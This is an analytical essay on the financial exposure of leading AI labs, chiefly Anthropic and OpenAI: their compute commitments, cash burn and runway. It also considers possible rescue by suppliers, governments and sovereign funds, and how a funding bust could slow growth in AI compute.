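Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and could not cancel about 80% of it. By 2 November the total had grown to $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of that is in arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions it or its suppliers have yet to meet, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The other 76% is close to the 80% that Reuters reported.

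Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, it has promised to spend about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud business. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it told investors.

Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which would help if those businesses stayed solvent.

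### OpenAI's cash burn

OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. It lost $21 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). By the end of September 2026 its annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Blake's *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (2026). That was about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested. Blake attributes the difference to how people had counted revenue and sees no sign of a collapse in sales.

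OpenAI loses far more on its operations than Anthropic does. The Financial Times put OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in a single quarter (cited in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). That is about 24 times Anthropic's third-quarter loss.

OpenAI burned $8.5 billion in cash in 2025, meaning it spent that much more than it took in. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that its cash burn would reach $45 billion in 2026 and be $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI told investors in July that it expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. In the same presentation, it estimated its compute bill at $856 billion, up from $600 billion in February, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in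 cash in 2026* (2026) puts its commitments through 2030 at $750 billion. Some of the planned compute spending may therefore not be under contract yet, though the two figures come from different sources and dates.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Subtracting that from the $278 billion leaves a funding gap of about $156 billion through 2030. The gap is probably larger now, because the July projection predates the reported surge in spending. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) reports that the company was seeking up to $20 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That would cover less than six months of its 2026 cash burn.

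In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of its data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. But its compute plan grew by more than $250 billion between February and July, so it was not cutting back overall. Abandoning a planned expansion is also much easier than leaving a contract for finished buildings.

### How long the money would last

In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) writes that Anthropic could easily pay for its compute if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products is nearing saturation. The flotation has since made the second case less dangerous.

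A rough calculation for Anthropic starts with the $264 billion. It owes $69.8 billion on its commitments in the 12 months to September 2027. EconoTimes puts the payments due through 2030 at $447.5 billion. If that includes the first year, the remaining payments average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's expenses other than compute were about $5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of $20 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would use up $22 billion in the first year and about $68 billion in each later year. It would have about $20 billion left at the end of 2030. After that, its contracted payments fall to an average of about $30 billion a year.

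If revenue and non-compute costs both grew by 10% a quarter, Anthropic would use up only about $35 billion over two years and would then take in more than it spent. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, so 10% is a cautious assumption.

If investors paid the whole $122 billion in cash and OpenAI began 2026 with no other savings, it would have $77 billion at the end of the year after burning $45 billion. Under its plan, it would burn $40 billion in 2027 and about $64 billion a year after that. The 2027 figure seems to come from $105 billion in revenue and $145 billion in spending. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn $95 billion that year. If it froze its spending instead, it might keep losing about $54 billion a year, four times the quarterly loss the Financial Times reported.

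| Lab | Revenue | Spending | Shortfall in the first year | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Grows 10% a quarter | As contracted | $9bn | Never |
| Anthropic | Stays flat | As contracted | $22bn | After 2030 |
| Anthropic | Falls by half | As contracted | $56bn | Autumn 2029 |
| OpenAI | Grows as planned | As planned | $40bn | Mid-2028 |
| OpenAI | Stays flat | As planned | $95bn | Autumn 2027 |
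| OpenAI | Stays flat | Frozen at the 2026 level | $54bn | Mid-2028 |

The dates when OpenAI would run out of cash depend heavily on how much it starts with, which is not public. Every extra $10 billion would last about two months. It could also have less than $77 billion if some investors are paying in instalments.

Anthropic's finances are weaker than the table suggests. It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute it has arranged without fixing a price. If even a sixth of that came due before 2031, Anthropic would run out of money in the flat case. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic stops renting extra compute at short notice, which a company with flat sales would probably do.

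Either lab would start cutting back while it still had a year of money left. Suppliers that doubted it could pay would ask for deposits, and its staff would start looking for other jobs.

Still, Anthropic could keep training frontier models for several years without new investors. In the third quarter it was spending roughly $40 billion a year on compute, judging by its total costs. The $70 billion it has committed to pay over the following year would buy much more compute, especially since long contracts are cheaper per chip.

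### Costs a lab can cut quickly

Stopping a training run saves money only if the lab can hand back the chips. Anthropic could quickly give up the compute it rents at short notice, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter. It also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, under an agreement that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

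Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab saves almost nothing by cutting research, because it has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them. Once its customers are using all they want, it may as well run experiments on the rest. Long contracts protect research while the lab can pay its bills, but they also make it more likely that the lab will eventually run out of money. OpenAI could postpone any part of its plan that it has not yet signed contracts for, and much of the reduction would probably come from research.

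Most of Anthropic's compute seems to go to research. Herrera and Kahn report that serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which matches the 85% margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Its total compute cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, so about two-thirds of that spending went to something other than serving customers. On paper, Anthropic could stop developing models and become very profitable.

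Anthropic could not pause training for long, because its customers want the newest models. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models released in the previous six months, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). After a year's pause, its newest model would be at least a year old, and its customers have mostly moved on from models that old. Smaller final training runs would not save much, since experiments use far more research compute than final runs do.

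Anthropic also has a strategic reason to protect research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Managers who believe that would probably cut almost everything else before research.

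Cutting staff would save little. Anthropic earns more than $6.6 million a year per employee, which implies that it has several thousand employees. If it had 7,000 and each cost $1 million a year, dismissing a tenth of them would save $700 million, or 1% of the compute payments due over the next year. A hiring freeze would save less, and both measures would hurt the research that keeps customers paying.

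### Raising prices and renegotiating contracts

A 10% price rise would have brought Anthropic another $1.7 billion in the third quarter, three times its operating loss, if no customers had left. But prices have been falling. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue growth that quarter by about $600 million, and Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have been the reason. Anthropic's 85% margin leaves competitors plenty of room to undercut it. OpenAI is less able to start a price war if it has no new money. If either company ran short of money first, the other might be able to charge more.

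The labs' suppliers would have good reasons to renegotiate. If Google insisted on full payment and Anthropic went bankrupt, Google would have idle capacity and a worthless stake in the company. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon also has an option to invest $5 billion more and has promised Anthropic a credit facility that opens as it delivers compute. Amazon might prefer to let Anthropic spread its payments over more years, perhaps in return for more shares.

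Some suppliers would have less freedom to let customers pay late. Anthropic has committed to about $161 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom, which sought $60 billion of debt to pay for the chips. Broadcom would still have to pay its own lenders if Anthropic paid late. In a bust, many suppliers would also be short of cash.

Renegotiation would probably reduce future compute more than current compute. A cloud company that has already installed the chips would lose little by charging less for them, because few other customers would want them. It would save a lot by not building the next data centre. A lab could therefore keep its existing chips on easier terms but lose almost all the growth in compute it had planned.

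### Rescue by a larger company

A supplier would need a great deal of money to rescue a lab. Amazon's $5 billion option would cover less than a month of Anthropic's contracted payments. A company that bought OpenAI would also take on its losses. OpenAI's $45 billion cash burn in 2026 is about a quarter of what Microsoft expects to spend on data centres and equipment this year. Microsoft could afford that better than most companies, and it already has a large stake in OpenAI. Nvidia also has a reason to help, because it has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments in Ohio.

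Nobody could buy Anthropic without the agreement of its founders and its board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a single share held by its seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and the suppliers that invested $26 billion hold shares with no vote. The board answers to the trust, whose task is to balance profit against the company's stated mission of developing AI responsibly. The founders and the board could refuse a buyer for years while the company had plenty of cash, but they would have little choice once it could not pay its bills.

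### Labs with richer parents

xAI, the lab founded by Elon Musk, already has a richer owner. It belongs to SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in its own flotation in June 2026. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, and Parekh credits its AI business. Part of that business is renting chips to Anthropic, which pays it $15 billion a year. If Anthropic gave notice, SpaceX would lose that income within three months but would have the chips back for xAI. A bust could thus leave xAI with more compute and less money.

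Google DeepMind doesn't need its own investors because its parent, Alphabet, generates roughly $185 billion of cash a year from operations. DeepMind would be the safest of the leading labs in a credit crunch. But Alphabet now spends more cash than its operations generate, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. Anthropic, by contrast, had positive free cash flow in the first half of the year.

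A parent company can also decide that AI research isn't worth the money, as Google decided about data centres in 2009. If Anthropic failed, Alphabet would lose cloud revenue and have to choose between giving the spare chips to DeepMind and cutting its losses. Meta rents out little compute, so nearly all its chips serve its own products and models. Mark Zuckerberg can protect Meta's lab as long as advertising pays for it.

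The independent labs have no income outside AI to protect them, but they don't have to compete for money with a search or advertising business. A lab with a rich parent company would more easily survive a revenue shortfall confined to AI, but Anthropic might do better than Meta's lab if advertising slumped while demand for AI stayed strong.

### If a lab failed

If one lab failed, it would probably do little to slow the next year's models, because almost everything the lab had used would still exist. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX own most of the chips Anthropic rents, and could use them for something else as soon as Anthropic stopped paying. A buyer could keep selling access to Anthropic's models. Rivals would offer its researchers jobs within days. Some independent inventors made a similar move into company laboratories during the Great Depression. The leading labs are often only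 a few months apart, so a rival would soon match whatever the failed lab had been about to release.

Concentrating research in fewer labs might even speed up progress for a while, because competing labs run many of the same experiments in secret. Suppose two labs each use 50,000 chips for research, including 20,000 for experiments that the other lab also runs. A merged lab could run those experiments once and have 20,000 chips free for new work. But a single management might reject an unusual idea that one of two rivals would have tried.

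The transfer itself would take time. A team that moves has to learn another company's software and rebuild its tools, and some of its members will go elsewhere. A half-finished training run is of little use to people who don't know how it was set up. These problems would be much smaller in a takeover that kept the team together than in a bankruptcy that scattered it.

It matters much more whether the new owners would use the chips for research. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 to serve customers and 70,000 for research. A buyer short of cash keeps serving the customers, rents 50,000 chips to other businesses and leaves 20,000 for research. Every chip is still running, but research compute has fallen by more than 70%. A cloud company that got the chips back because nobody was paying enough for AI would have a strong reason to do this, while a rival that took the customers because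 its own models were better would not.

Chips that haven't been made yet are the most vulnerable. Anthropic's contracted payments from late 2027 to 2030 average about $116 billion a year, and cloud companies and chipmakers are expanding partly because they expect that money. If Anthropic failed and its rivals absorbed half of that demand, suppliers would lose about $58 billion of expected sales a year. They would order less equipment, which would reduce the supply of compute two or three years later. OpenAI has bigger plans and less money than Anthropic, so its failure is more likely and would hurt suppliers more. If OpenAI failed because Anthropic and Google had won its customers, those two companies would need many of the same chips, but other labs would be unlikely to take over its contracts if the cause was that customers had stopped spending.

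## Governments and sovereign funds as backers in a bust

If private investors gave up on AI, labs and data centre builders would turn to governments and to sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state. These backers can wait longer for a profit than most investors, and some want AI for military or political reasons whether or not it is profitable. A determined state could keep one lab going or build its own programme, but none has offered anything close to what the whole industry spends. Madhani and Rugaber (2026), in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, put the biggest technology firms' spending on data centres in 2026 at roughly $800 billion.

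### What OpenAI asked Washington for

OpenAI wanted federal support for AI infrastructure long before credit tightened. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the Department of Energy that it favoured government loans, guarantees and promises to buy computing power. That October, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked the White House science office for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers of products such as electrical transformers. He also asked for an existing tax credit for chip factories to be extended to AI servers and data centres.

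The tax credit was potentially the most valuable item. It pays chipmakers 35% of what they invest, and they can take it as cash even if they owe no tax. If half of the big technology firms' spending in 2026 had qualified, the government would have owed them about $140 billion for that year. In a credit crunch, such a credit would help builders because they would have to find only 65 cents of each dollar themselves. It would do much less for a company that had stopped building because it had no customers.

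OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused an uproar when she suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2025 that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. A backstop is a promise to cover losses or buy what others will not. Suppose the government guaranteed $100 billion of data centre loans and the interest rate fell from 9% to 6%. Builders would save $3 billion a year, and taxpayers would pay nothing at first. If a third of the loans then defaulted and lenders recovered 30 cents on the dollar, taxpayers would owe about $23 billion.

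Friar quickly said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions" (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one company failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

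OpenAI did not drop its other requests. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) pointed out that the subsidies in Lehane's letter could still help the companies building OpenAI's data centres. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the White House about any plans to support AI firms with public money. In January 2026 she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while the public covered the cost of possible failure, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

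### What the United States has spent

The administration has been more willing to buy shares than to guarantee loans. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 a share, Tom's Hardware reported, by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The stake cost about $8.9 billion, but Intel had already been awarded those grants, so the deal brought it little new money.

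The US government has announced 49 such investments since January 2025, worth $30.8 billion, according to a Council on Foreign Relations count cited in Osmonbekov (2026), *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*. That equals two weeks of the technology firms' data centre spending, and many of the investments, such as those supporting mining companies, have little to do with AI.

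Federal lending is larger, with about $250 billion available from the Energy Department's lending office, according to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects*. That is almost four months of the firms' spending. In July 2026 the office agreed to lend a Texas utility up to $3.26 billion for roughly 100 power line projects. The department's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026) presented the loan as a way to lower electricity bills, but Patteson's *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (2026) linked the projects to demand from data centres. A few weeks earlier, the department had also offered $17.5 billion of conditional loans for nuclear reactors (Revell 2026, *Energy secretary says $17.5B in loans will help*).

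These loans pay for power, which many data centres are waiting for, but they would not pay for the computing equipment, which is most of the cost. A neocloud that had lost its lenders could end up with a good grid connection but no computing equipment.

Military and intelligence agencies could become bigger customers of AI companies. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American AI companies would seek more defence work in a bust because the government is a reliable buyer. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. At its maximum value, Anthropic's contract would cover about one day of the payments it owes suppliers in the year to September 2027, which average about $190 million a day.

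In a May 2026 letter, OpenAI urged congressional leaders to secure "strategic compute", a supply of chips, data centres and power under government control, and compared it to the national oil reserve (Lehane, 2026). Altman had already suggested a "strategic national reserve of computing power" in 2025, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. OpenAI's letter cited a report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI, which is enough for roughly one 200-megawatt campus. Defence funding can also be cut for reasons unrelated to AI, as happened to DARPA's researchers in the 1970s.

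The administration usually wants something in return. It asked for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from some chip sales to China, and later 25% on more powerful chips. It obtained veto rights over some decisions at U.S. Steel. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI floated giving the government a 5% stake, days after delaying the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) had found in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public a share of such companies.

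A government stake would give OpenAI cash to survive a bust only if the government paid for it. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, a 5% stake was worth about $43 billion, almost as much as OpenAI expected to burn that year. If OpenAI gave the government the shares to win goodwill, it would raise no money, though lenders might assume that the government would protect its stake.

### Is AI too big to fail?

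In November 2025 the usual view was that AI companies would not need a government bailout. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argued that technology companies fail all the time and that nothing in the industry resembles a bank whose collapse would bring down others. On 21 October 2026, during a global fall in technology shares, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still dismissed the idea of "systemic" risk from AI (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*).

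A month later the White House intervened at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs, one of them with a woman American officials suspected of spying for China. Trump's allies argued that Huang was "too big to fail" (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026, *Too big to fail*). Trump phoned into a board meeting to plead for Huang, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The S&P 500 rose by 4.7% that day. Osmonbekov reports that Trump had also assured the board that the administration would not punish Nvidia for possible breaches of export or securities law if it took Huang back.

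The episode cost taxpayers nothing, so it is poor evidence that Trump would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI companies. But it shows that he will act quickly when a fall in AI shares threatens the wider market. Madhani and Rugaber write that gains from AI shares had boosted consumer spending, and that some economists feared growth would slow if the fall continued. A president worried about slower growth might first try measures that need no money from Congress.

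Some critics say an AI bailout has already begun. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They count two recent measures as covert. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data centre bonds from its rules, which makes the debt easier to sell. In November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for data centres and energy projects, but the House had yet to vote on it. Raskin (2026), in *Comments from the Editors*, also calls the bill the start of an AI bailout.

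"Bailout" seems too strong a word for either measure. Faster permits would remove one of the most common causes of delay, but they would do little for a developer who can't borrow. Looser bond rules might attract a few more buyers, but seeing less information about a borrower is unlikely to reassure investors who already doubt it.

An overt bailout would face opponents in both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders said that "Big Tech oligarchs" should rescue failing AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project urged Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, to reject any use of public funds. On the right, Horowitz (2026) recalled in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009 helped create the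 Tea Party, the conservative movement against government spending.

Opposition to a rescue can collapse in a panic, though. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue for the banks. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. The sum was nearly as large as a year of today's data centre spending, so the American government could find that much money if it were frightened enough. But the failure of OpenAI would probably cause less alarm, because its customers could switch to Claude or Gemini the same afternoon, whereas bank failures in 2008 might have stopped cash machines from working.

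The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, could act without a vote in Congress. In the spring of 2020 it promised to buy up to $750 billion of company debt. Private investors started lending again as soon as they heard this, and the Fed bought only about $14 billion. A similar promise could end a credit crunch for financially sound data centre builders at very little cost. But since 2010 the law has required emergency lending by the Fed to be open to many borrowers, so the Fed could not design a programme to save one lab. It would also be awkward for the Fed to rescue AI borrowers while raising interest rates to fight inflation.

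### The Gulf funds

The Gulf monarchies have large savings from oil and gas and don't need a legislature's approval to invest them. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have promised large investments in the United States. The Emirates promised the most, $1.4 trillion over ten years. These promises cover aircraft, energy and much else besides AI, and the funds have paid in far less than the promised amounts.

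Abu Dhabi set up MGX, a fund for AI and related technology, in 2024. It has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and was one of the four original equity backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Companies announce the size of a funding round but seldom each investor's share, so it is hard to say how much MGX has paid. In October 2025, in its most prominent deal, MGX joined BlackRock, Nvidia and others in agreeing to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion, including debt. Most of that money goes to Aligned's previous owners, so little of it pays for new capacity.

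Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had assets of about $913 billion at the end of 2024, more than the technology firms spend on data centres in a year. It could not spend most of that on AI, because much of it is in Saudi companies and construction projects that the fund cannot sell quickly. PIF owns Humain, an AI company that builds data centres in Saudi Arabia and invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and in December 2025 it agreed to a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield.

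Gulf sovereign funds want profits, but their governments also want chips and data centres at home. American export rules let Washington decide how many advanced chips the Gulf can buy, and in May 2025 the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres as part of a deal for a huge campus in Abu Dhabi. In a message to staff that Wired published that July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the Middle East could supply $100 billion or more. He worried that investors who might pay for the next round would gain influence over the company. That influence would be much greater in a bust, when a lab might have no other source of money.

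Gulf funds have rescued companies before. In November 2007 the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $7.5 billion into the American bank Citigroup, which was losing heavily on mortgages. The investment paid 11% interest, but the fund had to convert it into shares at more than $31 each, starting in 2010, when they were worth about $4. PIF and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala later supplied $60 billion of SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which bought stakes in technology startups. After heavy losses, SoftBank had to pay for the second fund itself. Gulf funds may therefore invest early in an AI bust, when prices first look cheap, and invest much less if prices keep falling.

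The effect of oil is harder to predict. The energy shock of 2026 raised interest rates for data centre builders, but it would have raised Gulf incomes wherever exports could still get out. The United States was still at war with Iran in November. Saudi Arabia can pipe some of its oil to the Red Sea, but Qatar's liquefied gas tankers must pass through the Strait of Hormuz, beside Iran. A government under attack may also prefer to spend its savings on defence and repairs at home.

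A worldwide recession would be worse for labs hoping for Gulf money, because it could lower oil prices. If Saudi Arabia exports six million barrels a day, a $20 fall in the price of a barrel would cost it about $44 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026. An AI crash deep enough to weaken the world economy could shrink the Gulf's spare cash just as labs sought it.

### China's funds and banks

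China's government has financed chipmaking through a national fund since 2014. The third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), a third of it from the six largest state banks. A separate national AI fund began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That month the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) over five years to companies in the AI industry, much of it as loans.

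All three are small beside American private spending. The chip fund equals about three weeks of that spending, although the fund will take years to invest the money. Chinese technology companies also spend less than their American rivals. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon spent more than that in the third quarter of 2026.

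But Chinese state money would be valuable in a bust because it does not shrink when the market falls. It helped Chinese chipmakers keep buying equipment through the 2023 slump. The government wants China to make its own chips, and a slump makes foreign equipment easier to buy. Some of the money has been wasted. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, went into bankruptcy proceedings in 2021, and investigators detained the chip fund's former manager the following year. Beijing may accept a few expensive failures to end its dependence on foreign suppliers.

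### Would an American bust favour China?

Chatham House argued in December 2025 that an AI investment bust would lead American labs to raise prices, shrink and retreat to wealthy customers and defence work. Chinese companies would sell cheaper, open models to everyone else, especially in poorer countries that already buy Chinese phones and solar panels. Once a country had built its services on Chinese AI, switching would be costly. In Chatham House's view, China is less exposed to a crash because its money comes from the state as well as private investors, and because its companies emphasise practical uses over breakthroughs.

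The argument rested partly on a claim that language models had stopped improving, but they kept improving in 2026. In May, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry. An American bust is therefore more likely to begin with debt or disappointing profits than with stalled progress, and the labs would still have models to sell that Chinese rivals could not match.

China also looks less protected from a bust than supposed. Chinese AI shares fell in the second half of 2026, so the doubts that hurt American companies affected investors there too. The fall matters most for independent labs such as Z.ai and MiniMax, which sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and, like OpenAI, have no older business to support them. Alibaba and Tencent can fall back on shopping and games. The state also tends to support share prices. When Chinese markets plunged in April 2025, a state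 investment company bought funds that track them, and the central bank promised to lend it more. Such purchases help existing shareholders but don't give labs cash to rent chips.

Chinese labs are constrained more by a shortage of advanced chips than by money, because the United States restricts exports and Chinese factories can't yet make enough good ones. A bust could ease that shortage if Nvidia, short of American customers, pressed harder to sell to China. The American government takes a cut of those sales, which gives it a reason to agree. Chatham House thinks Washington might instead tighten controls to protect its lead. Washington's decision could affect China's position more than anything China's own funds do.

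China has a lasting advantage in electricity. Lehane, who had an obvious interest in alarming the White House, reported in a 2025 letter that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. Power stations would still be there after a crash, so China could expand its AI computing capacity quickly once it had the chips.

Chatham House's argument is more convincing about market share than about the frontier. If American spending fell by half, it would still be about $400 billion a year, more than eight times the whole of China's latest chip fund. American labs would probably keep the best models, while Chinese companies might win many customers who care more about price. The gap would narrow mainly because American labs had slowed. That might slow Chinese labs too, since part of their progress has come from matching results that American labs had already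 shown were possible.

### Which gaps states could fill

The table compares each sum with the technology firms' spending of $2.2 billion a day. Many of the sums cover several years, so the comparison makes them look larger than they are. The table includes Europe, where Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, would cost about €30 billion.

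| Source | Amount | Equivalent in technology firms' spending |
|---|---|---|
| American government stakes in companies since January 2025 | $30.8bn | 2 weeks |
| American energy lending capacity | $250bn | 16 weeks |
| AI money for American spy agencies | $9bn | 4 days |
| Qatar's venture with Brookfield | $20bn | 9 days |
| China's third chip fund | $47.5bn | 3 weeks |
| China's national AI fund | $8bn | 4 days |
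| Bank of China's five-year promise | $137bn | 9 weeks |
| Europe's gigafactories | €30bn | just over 2 weeks |

States could rescue one lab. OpenAI expects to burn about $40 billion in 2027 and more in later years, and two or three Gulf funds together could cover a year or two of that. The American government could cover all of it if Congress agreed, but Congress seems unlikely to agree unless the failure threatened the wider economy. Sacks had a point that other companies would replace a failed lab, and with several strong competitors remaining, a government would find it hard to justify saving one.

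A national programme is more realistic. At $8.2 billion for 200 megawatts, $80 billion would build about two gigawatts of data centres a year. That sum is a tenth of the private spending and about 0.25% of American GDP, a third of NASA's share in 1966, at the height of the race to the Moon. China could afford something similar, but it would struggle to get the chips.

No government is likely to pay for the whole buildout. If private spending fell by half, replacing the lost half would cost about $400 billion a year. Loan guarantees could make public money go much further in a credit crunch, when demand is strong but lenders are scared. In a revenue shortfall, the government would be guaranteeing loans for data centres with too few customers.

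Aid that lawmakers must approve also tends to come late. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, but the government did not finalise its award to TSMC until November 2024. If a bust began in 2027 and Congress moved at that pace, the first large payments would arrive in 2029 or later, when OpenAI would probably have run out of cash. Central banks and sovereign funds can act within weeks, which makes them more useful in the first year.

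Public spending could keep data centres busy in a bust while research compute still fell, because very little of the money would go to the experiments that labs use to develop the next model. The US government has mostly paid for power lines, factories and minerals, and Lehane's strategic compute is for running finished models on government work. China's largest fund pays for chipmaking.

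## How much delay a bust would cause

In a bust, governments would replace only part of the money that private investors withdrew, so AI companies would buy fewer chips. The delay would depend on how much growth in research compute slowed and how closely AI progress follows that growth. If spending halved for two years and then grew again from the lower level, AI progress would probably be delayed by one to two years. The delay could be only a few months for systems that were already close when the bust began, or if AI was doing much of the research.

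### Chips already bought keep working

A dollar spent on AI chips bought about 45% more computing power each year from 2023 to 2025, or 49% more after inflation, according to Epoch AI. That is faster than the 30% a year typical of earlier periods. Computing power per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year. If chip spending grows at the same rate, the computing power that companies buy is growing about 2.47-fold a year (1.70 for spending × 1.45 for computing power per dollar). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reaches almost the same figure, 2.5, by counting the chips sold.

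Suppose companies bought 100 units of computing power this year and chips last five years. At that growth rate, the past five years' purchases add up to a stock of about 166 units. Next year's stock then depends on spending:

| Chip spending next year | Units bought | Stock at the end of the year | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 70% | 247 | 410 | 147% |
| Stays the same | 145 | 309 | 86% |
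| Falls by half | 73 | 236 | 42% |
| Stops | 0 | 164 | −2% |

If spending halved for a year, the stock would therefore still grow by 42%, but it would end the year 42% below trend. After two years of spending at the lower level, it would be 67% below trend.

The table assumes that companies cut spending on chips in the same proportion as everything else. They might cut chips much more, since they can finish a building and leave it partly empty. If computing equipment is two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, a company that halves its total spending but keeps its spending on buildings unchanged has to cut equipment by three-quarters. The stock of chips would then grow by only 20%.

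### How long AI chips last

Whether chips last three years or seven makes little difference to the effect of a short bust, because companies have been buying so many more chips each year that few of those in use are old. If spending halved for a year, the stock of chips would grow by 36% with a three-year lifespan and by 43% with a seven-year lifespan.

Chip life matters more in a long bust. After three years without purchases, 84% of the chip stock would survive if chips last five years, and none would if they last three. Greenstein, the Harvard economist, told Transformer that AI data centres might have a shelf life of only three to five years, whereas fibre ducts last for decades. Perez's comparison with steel plants fits this well, because a plant that wears out in five years is of little use to anyone who wants to expand in the sixth.

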